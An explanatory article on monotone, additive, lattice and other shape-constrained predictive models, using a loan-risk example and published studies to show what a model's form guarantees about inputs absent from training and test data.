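# Monotone, additive and other constrained model forms: what they guarantee about untested inputs

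## What the form of a model can guarantee about inputs nobody tested

A predictive model is a function that takes a list of features, such as a loan applicant's debt-to-income ratio, number of late payments and years in the current job, and returns a score, such as an estimated chance of default. A learning algorithm usually picks this function from a large family of candidates by fitting past examples, and the developer then measures its accuracy on a test set of examples held back from training. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) formally describes an unknown process f* that links inputs to outcomes and a learned function f that approximates f* but may come from a different family.

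The functional form of a model limits which functions the training algorithm can choose from. A developer can require the model to be a sum of separate curves, one per feature, or require that its score never fall when late payments rise. Every function the algorithm can choose then has the required property, even at inputs that appear in no data set. A behavioural guarantee is a statement of this kind about the model's output, proved for every input in a stated domain, which is usually a range for each feature.

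### Why a test set leaves most behaviour open

A model with ten features, each taking ten values, has ten billion possible inputs. A test set of a million different applicants covers at most 0.01% of them. At a million outputs per second, a developer could compute all ten billion in about three hours, but nobody has ten billion recorded outcomes to compare them with. With twenty features, computing every output at that speed would take about three million years. Ten values is also very coarse for a feature like income.

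A test set does support a conclusion about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Their paper examines behaviour that this conclusion doesn't cover. They trained models on the same data with the same specification, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed used to start training. The models performed equally well on held-out data but diverged on stress tests, which probe a model with specially designed inputs. This happened in every application: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

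The divergence between the retrained models is more informative than a uniform drop in accuracy would have been. A mismatch between the training data and the real world could explain every model failing in the same way. These models differed because the training data did not determine the behaviour, so it depended on the random seed.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied models that classify strings of parentheses. The training data fit both the rule that a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the rule that its parentheses nest properly. Either rule gives perfect accuracy on similar data, but they disagree on a string such as ")(", which has equal numbers but does not nest. Only such strings reveal which rule a model has learned.

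Models with similar accuracy can also give different predictions for the same person. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) presents corrections that reduce this disagreement while keeping accuracy competitive. However, agreement among models does not prove that their prediction for any particular input is correct.

Milani Fard (2020), a Google engineer introducing a software library for constrained models, writes that flexible models often behave "unexpectedly and even wildly" where data are sparse. Developers commonly add regularizers, which penalize complicated functions. These can make a model's predictions more reasonable away from the data, but he notes that they cannot guarantee reasonable behaviour across the whole input space.

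### Three ways for an input to be unseen

An unseen input is one that was in neither the training data nor the test data. It may contain a new value within the known range, such as a debt-to-income ratio of 38% when the lender has records for 37% and 39%. It may be a new combination of known values, such as six late payments and twenty years in one job, when many past applicants had each but none had both. Or it may contain a value outside the known range, such as a ratio of 140% when the highest on record was 60%.

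New combinations make up nearly all of the ten billion inputs above. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, give an example from a project to predict which IBM employees would resign. If the data contain one employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody similar, a prediction for someone like that employee rests entirely on inductive bias, the assumptions built into the family of functions. The project had a person inspect such cases.

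Every model has assumptions like these, even if its developers never chose any. Choosing the form deliberately lets someone write the assumptions down and work out what they imply.

### A loan model that is additive and monotone

The following model, invented for illustration, will serve as the running example:

score = −2 + f1(debt-to-income) + f2(late payments) + f3(years in job)

Across the input domain, f1 rises from −1.0 to 1.5 as the debt-to-income ratio increases, and f2 rises from 0 to 2.0 as late payments increase. f3 falls from 0.5 to −1.0 as years in the job increase, so a longer job history lowers the score. The curves can bend, level off or jump, as long as f1 and f2 never fall and f3 never rises.

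This model is additive, meaning that its score is a constant plus one function per feature. Each function, called a shape function, is the curve that gives one feature's contribution. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, notes that linear models are peculiar in that the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, so knowing the function's local shape is enough to know its global shape. Other additive models lack this property, but they still keep the features' contributions separate.

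The model is also monotone in all three features, meaning that the score never moves in the wrong direction when one of them rises and all other features stay fixed. Neither additivity nor monotonicity implies the other. The product of two positive numbers is monotone in both but is not a sum of separate curves. An additive model with a U-shaped curve for age is not monotone in age.

The score is on the log-odds scale. If p is the probability of default, the log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p), so p = 1/(1+e^(−score)). A score of 0 means 50%, a score of −2 means 11.9% and a score of 1 means 73.1%. Many classifiers add up contributions on this scale because a sum of curves can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a real model of this type, which predicts whether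 a released prisoner will face arrest within three years. It uses five yes-or-no items about past arrests and age, each worth plus or minus one point. A total of one point means a risk of 50.0%, and each point adds exactly 1 to the log-odds, so two points mean 73.1% and three mean 88.1%. Totals run from −1 to 4, so the model can return only six different probabilities.

The loan model's log-odds score is additive, but its probability is not, which matters when someone reads the curves. Going from the bottom to the top of the late-payments curve always adds 2.0 to the score. This raises the probability from 4.7% to 26.9% for an applicant who starts at −3, and from 26.9% to 73.1% for one who starts at −1. The probability is still monotone, because a higher score always means a higher probability.

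If the number of late payments increases for any applicant in the domain and the other two features stay the same, the predicted probability of default will not fall. The constant, f1 and f3 do not change, so the change in score is the change in f2, which cannot be negative. This holds even if nobody like this applicant has ever applied before.

An applicant with more late payments can still get a lower score than a different applicant with fewer, because the guarantee only compares an applicant with an altered copy of the same applicant. For example, someone with the most late payments in the domain, the lowest debt ratio and the longest job history scores −2 − 1.0 + 2.0 − 1.0 = −2, or 11.9%. Someone with no late payments, the highest debt ratio and a brand-new job scores −2 + 1.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 0, or 50%.

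The form also affects how much there is to check. An additive model of ten features with ten values each has ten billion possible inputs, but a constant and 100 curve values determine all its outputs. This makes it possible to compute worst-case outputs exactly, as a later section explains.

What a model's form guarantees about an untested input depends on why the input is untested. If only the combination of feature values is new, the curves an additive model has already fitted to other people's data fully determine the score. Additivity helps less when a value itself is new, because the curve has a gap there that still has to be filled. If the curve is monotone, the score at 38% must lie between the scores at 37% and 39%, other features being equal. Above the highest known value, an increasing curve can't fall below its value at that point, but it has no upper limit. Even the lower limit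 holds only if the developer extended the monotonicity rule beyond the known range.

### A guaranteed output can be wrong

The guarantees so far describe the model's predictions, not whether applicants actually default. The loan model's form guarantees that late payments add the same amount to the log-odds however long someone has been in their job. If late payments are a far worse sign in people who have just changed jobs, the guarantee still holds for every applicant, but the predictions for those people are wrong. A rule that the score must rise with late payments has the same weakness if, in some group of borrowers, default actually becomes less likely as late payments increase.

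Philosophers of science make a similar distinction. Räz separates understanding of a model, which concerns the function it computes, from understanding with a model, which concerns the world. He sets the second aside when explaining why linear and additive models are easy to grasp. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) goes further, arguing that a model can predict outcomes reliably, and an explanation can describe the model faithfully, without either fact showing that the model works the way the phenomenon does. The same applies to models that need no separate explanation, because an exact view of a model's curve shows only the model. Judging whether predictions on unseen inputs are likely to be accurate takes other evidence, which a later section covers.

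### The case for models that are interpretable in themselves

A lender could instead train an unrestricted model, a "black box" too complicated for anyone to follow, and add a method that explains its decisions afterwards. Rudin argues against this for high-stakes decisions. She describes interpretable models as usually "constrained in model form", for example by monotonicity or additivity, and such a model is its own explanation. She argues that a separate explanation must misrepresent the black box somewhere, because if it matched perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the reader does not know which cases those are.

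Worse, an explanation can agree with a model's outputs and still describe a different calculation. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so an explanation based on race could match the predictions fairly well, although the model never uses race. The match depends on that correlation, so the explanation can give a different prediction from the model for a person whose age and record depart from the usual pattern. Such disagreements would barely affect the average agreement measured on ordinary cases.

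Varshney and Alemzadeh reach the same position from safety engineering. They define safety as reducing both the expected harm and the harm that comes from not knowing the probabilities. The best strategy, where possible, is to exclude a hazard instead of controlling it, as when an airship's builders avoid using hydrogen. They count interpretable models as inherently safe design in this sense, since people can inspect the model and remove patterns that will not last. In the IBM project, readable rules exposed a pattern that would not hold in future because it came from contracts binding employees to stay for a fixed period after an acquisition. They argue that explaining a black box afterwards does not qualify, because the explanation is not the rule that makes the predictions.

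Many explanation methods report something exact about a single prediction, such as the gradient (how fast the output changes as each feature changes) or SHAP values, which divide the prediction among the features. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such an explanation, if computed perfectly, rules out any behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible. If the reader knows only that the function is differentiable, a gradient does not. Given any finite set of other inputs, one can change the function in a tiny neighbourhood of the explained point so that it has the reported gradient, without changing its outputs on those inputs. SHAP values fail in the same way for decision trees of unlimited depth. Adding any finite number of explanations does not help.

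The explanations become informative once the reader knows that the function comes from a sufficiently restricted class. One prediction and one gradient fully determine a linear function, for example. But Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values remain uninformative even for additive models if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged. A loan applicant who receives three contributions learns one point on each of three curves, and the rest of each curve could have almost any shape. The guarantees in this section come from having the curves themselves or a proven rule about them. The paper applies a strict standard, certainty about behaviour on tabular data, and accepts that explanations remain useful for exploring data and debugging code.

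*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models. It argues that explanations added after training can succeed in principle, but that standard practice cannot guarantee they will, because nobody trained the model to support them.

Advocates of constraints disagree about how much they reduce accuracy. Rudin calls the trade-off between constraints and accuracy a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features; in a project on New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1%. Varshney and Alemzadeh expect that constraints might reduce accuracy somewhat on standard measures, but think the safety is worth it. Milani Fard warns that switching to simpler models can reduce accuracy a great deal, and recommends flexible models with shape constraints, which are rules such as monotonicity on how the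 output may change as the inputs change. These guarantees don't make a model readable, since a large model can satisfy a monotonicity rule for every input and still be impossible for a person to follow. Rudin places such "lightly constrained" models at one end of a spectrum, with fully transparent ones at the other.

### Agreement between a user and a model

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition of interpretability that makes the problem of unseen inputs explicit. A model is interpretable to a user if, for every input, running the model and translating its output into human terms gives the same result as translating the input into human terms and letting the user work out the answer. If the results match only on some inputs, the model is partially interpretable.

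Under this definition, agreement on the training samples doesn't prove agreement on other inputs. A user might predict the loan model correctly on ten thousand past applications and be wrong on the next one. Checking every case directly requires a table whose size grows exponentially with the number of features. For an image of 100 black-or-white pixels, the table has 2^100 rows, about 10^30. Barbiero and colleagues therefore look for models that take less work to check because they replace raw inputs with a smaller set of meaningful variables and are composed of simple parts that each use few of those variables.

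In their follow-up paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that users need to be able to predict a model's outputs and also to know its structural properties, such as linearity or monotonicity, which determine what the model can and cannot do. Which properties help depends on the user. They give the example of a student who can reason only by adding up separate effects. This student will never reproduce a model whose output is high when exactly one of two conditions holds, because the effect of each condition reverses when the other is present. They treat monotonicity as essential in medical risk scoring, so they would rule out an unconstrained neural network there, however accurate it was.

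The loan model passes this test for anyone who can read three curves and add four numbers. A clerk with the curves on paper can confirm the agreement one curve at a time, and the agreement then holds for every combination of values on the curves.

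## Stating the required behaviour as a rule for every input

A lender might expect late payments to count against an applicant. Nobody can prove that a model meets this expectation until it is more exact. It could be about two real applicants or about one applicant and an altered copy, "count against" might or might not allow the score to stay level, and nobody has named a range. This version settles those points:

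For every applicant x in the input domain and every increase c > 0 that stays within the domain, f(x with c more late payments) ≥ f(x).

Here f is the risk score, and the two applications differ only in late payments. The ≥ sign allows the score to stay the same when late payments change, which > would rule out. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) defines monotonicity this way.

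The rule does not refer to any data set. *Multidimensional Shape Constraints* (Gupta, Louidor and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a condition for calling something a shape constraint. Suppose a lender wants late payments to matter more than job history. If that means late payments account for more of the variation in scores among last year's applicants, then whether the model complies depends on who applied last year. Whether it complies with a rule about the function's own values does not depend on who applied.

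In *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice*, Narayan and Zhao (2020) fitted a curve for recommending coffee shops by distance, without a rule for how distance should affect the rating. Its ratings were sensible between 5 and 20 km, where they had many examples, but it rated shops 30 km away above shops 20 km away. Smoothing the curve did not fix this, but a rule that extra distance never raises the rating does.

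### Comparing two inputs and bounding one output

A monotonicity rule relates the outputs for two inputs, while a threshold rule limits a single output. For example, a threshold rule could require a predicted probability of default of at least 20% for every applicant with six or more late payments.

Neither kind of rule implies the other. A model that returns 5% for everyone is monotone, because its output never changes, but it violates the threshold rule. A model that returns 60% at six late payments and 30% at seven satisfies the threshold rule but is not monotone. The loan model is monotone by design, but its prediction for an applicant with the most late payments in the domain can be only 11.9%.

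The two kinds of rule are useful together, though. If a monotone model gives at least 20% to every applicant with exactly six late payments, it must also give at least 20% to every applicant with more than six. A later section uses this to compute worst cases, and another covers compound rules that need a solver.

Comparison rules also appear in law. According to the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, a credit scoring system may use age only if it treats applicants aged 62 or older at least as favourably as younger ones. One way to write this is credit(x, a) ≥ credit(x, b) for every applicant x, every age a of 62 or more and every age b below 62. This is weaker than monotonicity in age, because the score can rise and fall between 20 and 61 as long as it never exceeds the scores from 62 upwards. A developer who makes the score never fall with age will comply, but may also score 25-year-olds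 below 40-year-olds, which the rule does not require.

### The main shape constraints

In the table, a and b are two features, all other features stay fixed, and c and d are any positive steps. Each inequality must hold for all values in the domain. The last column shows whether a rule that holds for a log-odds score must also hold for the probability.

| Rule | Formula | Everyday example | Carries over to the probability? |
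|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity in a | f(a+c, b) ≥ f(a, b) | A larger house never has a lower predicted price | Yes |
| Diminishing returns in a | Monotone in a, and f(a+2c, b) − f(a+c, b) ≤ f(a+c, b) − f(a, b) | Each extra hour of revision adds no more marks than the last | No |
| Weak pairwise monotonicity, a over b | f(t+c, t) ≥ f(t, t+c) | Starting from equal counts, new late payments raise the risk at least as much as old ones | Yes |
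| Strong pairwise monotonicity, a over b | f(a+c, b) ≥ f(a, b+c) | Another felony raises the risk at least as much as another misdemeanour, whatever the record | Yes |
| Range dominance, a over b | f(a_max, b) − f(a_min, b) ≥ f(a, b_max) − f(a, b_min) | A web link's own click rate can change its predicted clicks more than the whole site's click rate can | No |
| Edgeworth | f(a+c, b+d) − f(a, b+d) ≥ f(a+c, b) − f(a, b) | An extra star adds more when more reviews stand behind it | No |
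| Trapezoid | Monotone in a, with f(a_min, b+d) ≤ f(a_min, b) and f(a_max, b+d) ≥ f(a_max, b) | More reviews make a one-star rating hurt more and a five-star rating help more | Yes |

The pairwise and dominance rules also require the score to be monotone in both a and b.

Converting log-odds to a probability keeps outputs in the same order, which explains the last column. A rule still holds after the conversion if each of its inequalities has a single output on each side. Rules about differences between outputs can fail, so whoever writes one has to choose which scale it applies to. Suppose one late payment raises the score from −3 to −2 and a second raises it to −1.2. The second payment adds less than the first on the log-odds scale, but it adds more to the probability, which goes from 4.7% to 11.9% to 23.1%.

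**Convexity and diminishing returns.** An increasing curve with diminishing returns is concave, which means its slope never increases. A convex curve's slope never decreases. Gupta, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization*, built models that can combine either property with monotonicity. It is easy to pick the wrong property. Narayan and Zhao want each extra kilometre to a coffee shop to lower the model's output less than the last, so their curve should be convex, falling steeply and then flattening. A concave rule would make each kilometre lower the output at least as much as the one before.

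Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, distinguish weak from strong pairwise monotonicity. Gupta and colleagues call the strong rule monotonic dominance. The weak rule applies only where the counts of the two kinds of event start out equal. Chen and Ye think the weak rule is right for recent and old late payments, because the effect of one more late payment depends on how many there are already. They want the strong rule where one kind of event is always more serious than the other, as with felonies and misdemeanours.

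Additive models have trouble with the strong rule because it requires the curve for a to be at least as steep at its flattest point as the curve for b is at its steepest. Chen and Ye prove, for differentiable curves, that if the curve for a levels off anywhere, the curve for b must be flat everywhere.

In their example, the predicted probability of default is 20% after one payment 30 to 59 days late, 30% after one payment more than 60 days late and 40% after two of the longer delays. The true figure for one delay of each length is 35%, but the data contain no such borrower. An additive model can fit all the data exactly and still give this borrower 20% + 30% = 50%. The borrower could then lower the predicted risk to 40% by letting the shorter delay run past 60 days.

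The same thing happened with real records of reoffending from Broward County, Florida. An additive neural model that satisfied the weak rule assigned a contribution of 0.37 to two felonies and 0.50 to one felony plus one misdemeanour. A model that handled the two counts jointly assigned 0.54 and 0.53, respectively. The models were almost equally good at ranking people by risk, so the usual performance measures showed little sign of the fault. Chen and Ye's training method penalizes violations on a grid of points, and they acknowledge that it does not yet certify the rule between those points.

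**Range dominance** compares the total effect of moving each feature across its whole range, so an additive model can satisfy it even if its curves flatten. In the loan model, the debt-to-income curve rises by 2.5 in total and the late-payments curve by 2.0, so debt range-dominates late payments. Extending the domain to include more late payments could reverse this. Strong pairwise monotonicity depends on units instead, because it compares one step in one feature with one step in the other, and a percentage point of debt is not obviously comparable to a late payment. Gupta and colleagues offer a version with a conversion rate between the two units.

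*Shape Constraints for Set Functions* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduced two trust constraints, Edgeworth and trapezoid, for cases where one feature indicates how far to trust another. The Edgeworth constraint is named after the economist Francis Edgeworth, who studied goods that make each other more valuable.

The Edgeworth constraint alone allows a shop's score to rise as it collects bad reviews. Suppose score = stars × confidence, with one to five stars and a confidence between 0 and 1 that grows with the number of reviews. An extra star adds more when confidence is high, as the constraint requires. But if a shop keeps a one-star average while its confidence grows from 0.1 to 0.9, its score also rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The trapezoid constraint forbids this, because more reviews must never raise the score at the lowest rating. It doesn't constrain the ratings in between, where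 the score could become less sensitive to an extra star as reviews accumulate.

An additive score can't express either kind of trust. An extra star adds the same amount however many reviews there are, so the score satisfies the Edgeworth inequality only as an equality, and the trapezoid constraint would force the curve for the number of reviews to be flat. For the number of reviews to affect trust in the rating, the score needs an interaction term, which depends on both features together.

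### Do the rules improve accuracy when the data shift?

Gupta and colleagues tested this by predicting install counts for apps in Google's Play Store. The five features were number of reviews, average rating, price, download size and content rating. They trained on the "Family" category, 18% of the 10,285 apps, and tested on the rest. Their monotonicity rules required that predicted installs never fall with more reviews or a higher average rating, and never rise with price. The Edgeworth rule linked reviews and average rating, and the range dominance rules put reviews above price and price above average rating.

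For comparison, they also split the apps at random and added the category as a sixth feature. These are the mean squared errors on the test apps, where lower is better:

| Constraints | Trained on Family, tested on other categories | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.279 | 1.234 |
| Monotonicity | 1.276 | 1.236 |
| Monotonicity and Edgeworth | 1.279 | 1.229 |
| Monotonicity and range dominance | 1.250 | 1.237 |
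| All of these | 1.252 | 1.246 |

The margins of error are at most 0.003 in the shifted test and about 0.01 in the random one. Under the shift, monotonicity alone made no clear difference, and adding range dominance cut the error by about 2%. With random splits, no constraint helped measurably. The 2% probably slightly overstates the benefit, since the reported dominance rules were the best of several the researchers tried. The margins for the shifted test come only from repeated training on the same split, so they don't measure how the results would change with a different training category.

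A second experiment used 300,000 labelled examples from the United States to predict what users wanted from a query, and tested on 350,000 from other countries. The baseline model was already monotone in 11 of its 19 features and had an error of 0.752. Edgeworth and dominance rules together reduced the error to 0.750, while trapezoid rules raised it to 0.764. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the trapezoid rules restricted the curves for individual features too much. They report no unconstrained model here, so the experiment does not measure the effect of monotonicity itself.

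Cotter and colleagues found a larger gain when they predicted puzzle sales from customer reviews, training on earlier periods and testing on the latest six months. Adding a trapezoid rule that gave more weight to ratings in longer reviews reduced a monotone model's test error by 9%, from 8,330 to 7,587. An unconstrained neural network had a training error of 562 but a test error of 8,323. This is weak evidence for a general benefit, because there were 155 puzzles for training and 199 for testing, and no margins of error were given.

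### Models that penalize good attributes

Wang and Gupta were interested in rules as ethical commitments, and their title refers to deontological ethics, which judges conduct by rules and duties instead of by consequences. They trained models to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam from two features, undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and LSAT (law school admission test) score. At an LSAT score of 15 in the dataset's units, a neural network predicted a higher chance of passing for a student with a GPA of 2.7 than for one with 3.5. At a GPA of 2.5, it predicted a higher chance for an LSAT score of 10 than for one of 15. Boosted trees and an additive model without constraints also predicted lower chances for some students with better results.

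The training set had 19,064 examples for only two features, but some regions contained few of them. An additive model with two monotonicity constraints removed the penalties and scored 94.97% accuracy on the test set, against 94.80% to 94.89% for the others. A model that predicted a pass for every student would score about the same, because 94.86% of the students in the dataset passed.

Wang and Gupta's credit example used records of 30,000 cardholders in Taiwan. The unconstrained model predicted a lower default rate for people five or six months behind on their bills than for people two or three months behind. Only 122 training examples were three or more months overdue, so the model had fitted noise. With two features, a monotonicity constraint fixed this without reducing accuracy. With all 24 features and six constraints, test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%. Wang and Gupta attribute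 the drop to the randomness of the sample, since training accuracy barely changed. But it amounts to about 70 more errors among 6,000 test cases, so the constraints may really have made the model less accurate.

### Individual rules and group averages

Many fairness measures compare groups. One-sided statistical parity, for instance, might require that the average score of richer students not exceed that of poorer students. A monotonicity rule compares students who differ only in wealth and doesn't guarantee the order of the group averages.

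Suppose a college's scoring model gives a poorer student one point more than a richer student with the same extracurricular activities:

| | Few activities | Many activities | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer students | 2 points (10% of them) | 8 points (90%) | 7.4 |
| Poorer students | 3 points (90%) | 9 points (10%) | 3.6 |

Every like-for-like comparison favours the poorer student, and the richer group still has twice the average. This is Simpson's paradox.

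Wang and Gupta prove that monotonicity limits the gap if scores are never negative. The richer group's average can be at most C times the poorer group's, where C is the largest ratio between the two groups' shares at any level of the other features. Here C is 90%/10% = 9, so the limit is 32.4. This is of little use here because the limit is tight only when the groups are similar in their other features.

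Equal averages guarantee even less about individuals. Wang and Gupta imagine a team that accepts every man above a certain height and every woman below it. If half of each sex is above that height, the team accepts men and women at equal rates, but at any given height it accepts only one sex.

In Wang and Gupta's experiment with school funding proposals, constraints favouring poorer schools and projects that reach more students reduced the largest parity violation from 0.0070 to 0.0002 with two features, and from 0.0075 to 0.0026 with 28. They also prove that the closest monotone version of a model never has a larger average violation between successive groups than the original model, although with more than two groups the largest violation for a single pair can increase.

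The individual rule holds for any future population, whereas a group average can change with the applicants. But the rule protects people only with respect to the features it covers. If another feature is closely correlated with poverty, the model can still put poorer schools at a disadvantage through that feature.

### When the direction of a rule depends on the decision

In the 1990s, a project on pneumonia care tried to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One system learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

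Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with some interaction terms on 9,847 patients from that period, and it learned the same thing. The model was also the most accurate of those they compared. Testing could not expose the problem, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients.

Two different probabilities are involved:

- the probability that this patient dies under usual care
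- the probability that this patient dies if the hospital sends them home

The records give good information about the first probability. An insurer forecasting deaths under hospitals' existing practices should want asthma to lower the prediction. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs the second probability, which asthma should raise. If a hospital sent asthmatic patients home because the model predicted a low risk, it would remove the care that had kept such patients alive.

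The rule "for every patient, asthma never lowers the predicted risk" is sensible for admissions but harmful for the insurer's forecast. A proof that the model obeys the rule would be equally valid in both cases.

Even for admissions, the rule constrains only the direction of asthma's effect. With the rule imposed, an additive model fitted to these records by standard methods would typically set the asthma term to zero, because the data favour a negative value. The model would then treat asthma as harmless, although untreated asthmatic patients are at much higher risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing the term or having an expert redraw it with a positive value. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, possibly for the same reason, so a rule about asthma alone would leave similar errors in place.

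### When no single direction is right

In the same pneumonia model, body temperature has a roughly U-shaped effect on risk. Risk is low between 36°C and 40°C, somewhat higher between 32°C and 36°C, and much higher above 40.5°C. Someone thinking only of fever might require that risk never fall as temperature rises.

As an invented example, suppose the true contribution of temperature to the log-odds is 0.4 at 33°C and 0 at 37°C. A model that obeys the fever rule can't give 33°C a higher contribution than 37°C. Its errors at the two temperatures therefore add up to at least 0.4, so at least one of them is 0.2 or more. If the true effect of temperature doesn't depend on the other features, this happens for every combination of their values. More data cannot remove this error, because the rule excludes every function that would fit.

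A unimodal rule is a better match. For a risk score, it requires the curve to fall until some turning point and rise afterwards, and training can find the turning point. Gupta and colleagues applied such a rule to the chance of successfully climbing Mount Rainier, which seemed to peak on summer days of average humidity. Over 464 days of records, the rule lowered the test error from 0.030 to 0.027, each with a margin of about 0.002. They chose the rule after a preliminary look at the data.

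Looking at the data first would also have caught the fever mistake, since a rule that fits the data badly usually raises the training error. But the asthma rule would raise the training error too, even though it is right for admissions. When a rule and the data conflict, someone who knows how the records were produced has to work out which to change.

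## Building a model that is monotone for every input

A lender has two ways to guarantee that its risk score never falls as late payments rise. It can choose a model form that is monotone by construction, meaning that every setting of the parameters obeys the rule, or it can train a flexible model and then prove that the trained model obeys it. Many developers instead only penalize violations during training, which makes them rarer but does not rule them out on inputs that training never sampled.

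### Linear models and splines

In a linear model, score = b + w1·x1 + … + wn·xn, raising feature j by c changes the score by wj·c, whatever the values of the other features. The model is therefore monotone in that feature exactly when wj is not negative. Training software can reset a weight to zero whenever an update makes it negative, or write the weight as v² and learn v, which can take any value. If a negative weight would fit the data better, the constrained weight usually ends up at zero, as with asthma in the pneumonia records.

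A spline is a curve made of simple pieces that meet at points called knots. Suppose the late-payments curve in the loan model consists of straight lines between knots at 0, 1, 3 and 6 late payments, with values 0, 0.8, 1.5 and 2.0. Because the pieces are straight, the three inequalities 0 ≤ 0.8 ≤ 1.5 ≤ 2.0 are enough to prove that the curve never falls between 0 and 6. The developer has to decide how the curve continues above six late payments. It can stay at 2.0 or keep rising without breaking the rule.

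With smooth pieces, checking the values at a few points is not enough to show that the curve never falls. The cubic curve through the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 equals −0.25 at x = 0.5, although the four values never fall. A common remedy is the B-spline, which builds the curve as a weighted sum of fixed, overlapping bumps. If the weights never decrease from one bump to the next, the curve never falls, because its slope is a sum of narrower bumps, each multiplied by a positive multiple of the difference between two neighbouring weights. For cubic splines, this condition also excludes some monotone curves.

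### Boosted trees

A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which holds a number. Boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. A sum of monotone trees is monotone, so the algorithm can enforce monotonicity one tree at a time.

Suppose a tree first splits applicants by whether they have more than two late payments. The algorithm calculates the best value for each side from the training examples, say 0.1 for applicants with two or fewer and 0.5 for the others. These values are in the right order. If they had been 0.5 and 0.1, the algorithm would have rejected the split and looked for another.

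Checking each split separately doesn't make the tree monotone, though. The tree might next split the applicants with few late payments by years in job, and the best value for those in brand-new jobs might be 0.7. Someone in a new job with two late payments would get 0.7, and a third late payment would lower this to 0.5. To prevent this, the algorithm takes the midpoint of the two original values, 0.3, and requires every leaf on the low side to be at most 0.3 and every leaf on the high side to be at least 0.3. The leaf for new jobs therefore gets 0.3 instead of 0.7.

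This works for every input because any applicant and a copy that differs only in having more late payments follow the same path through the tree until a question about late payments separates them. The original then reaches a leaf whose value is at or below that question's midpoint, and the copy reaches one whose value is at or above it. If no question separates them, they reach the same leaf. This reasoning doesn't depend on the training data, so it also covers numbers of late payments far above any on record.

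Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020) point out in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* that the midpoint limit is stricter than necessary. In their example, a tree's output must rise from left to right. The first split gives 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right, and the next divides the right side into a top part at 0.5 and a bottom part at 0.8. The points at the bottom left have a true value of 0.7. Predicting 0.7 there would not break the rule, since the leaf to their right is at 0.8, but the midpoint of the first split limits the prediction to 0.45.

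Auguste and colleagues' faster alternative limits the whole left side to the lowest value on the right, so these points get 0.5. Their slower one compares only leaves that lie opposite each other, so the points get 0.7, but it can take up to twice as long in extreme cases. They tested both on 48,842 census records by predicting whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, with constraints on age, education and working hours. Their best variant, which also discouraged splits on these three features near the top of the tree, reduced the loss (the error measure that training minimizes) by up to 1% early in training but by only about 0.1% where the loss was lowest. The midpoint's extra strictness therefore increased the loss very little in this case.

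Constraints can also leave a tree shallower than it needs to be. According to *Monotonic Constraints*, a documentation page for the widely used boosting library XGBoost, the faster training modes consider only a limited number of split points, and the constraints may eliminate all of them. The page suggests considering more split points. For trees that predict several outputs at once, XGBoost applies the constraint to each output separately. If the two child values for an output are in the wrong order, it gives both children the same value for that output.

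### Calibrated lattices

A lattice produces a continuous score and, unlike an additive model, lets features interact. TensorFlow Lattice, the library behind Narayan and Zhao's coffee shop curve, builds models of this kind. Each feature first passes through its own monotone curve, the calibrator, which converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The lattice stores a value for every corner of the resulting square or cube and interpolates between them. With two features a and b and four corner values, the score is

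f(a, b) = (1−a)(1−b)·θ00 + a(1−b)·θ10 + (1−a)b·θ01 + ab·θ11

Suppose a stands for late payments and b for how new the job is. For a long-held job, the corner values might be −3 with no late payments and −1 with the most. For a new job, they might be −2 and 1. Going from no late payments to the most then adds 2 to the log-odds for a long-held job and 3 for a new one.

The slope of f in the direction of a is (1−b)(θ10 − θ00) + b(θ11 − θ01), which is a weighted average of 2 and 3 in the example. If θ10 ≥ θ00 and θ11 ≥ θ01, the slope can't be negative, so checking these two inequalities between stored numbers proves that the score is monotone in a at every point of the square. Since the calibrator is monotone too, the score is monotone in the original feature. Some other shape constraints also reduce to inequalities between corner values, such as the Edgeworth rule, which requires θ11 − θ01 ≥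 θ10 − θ00.

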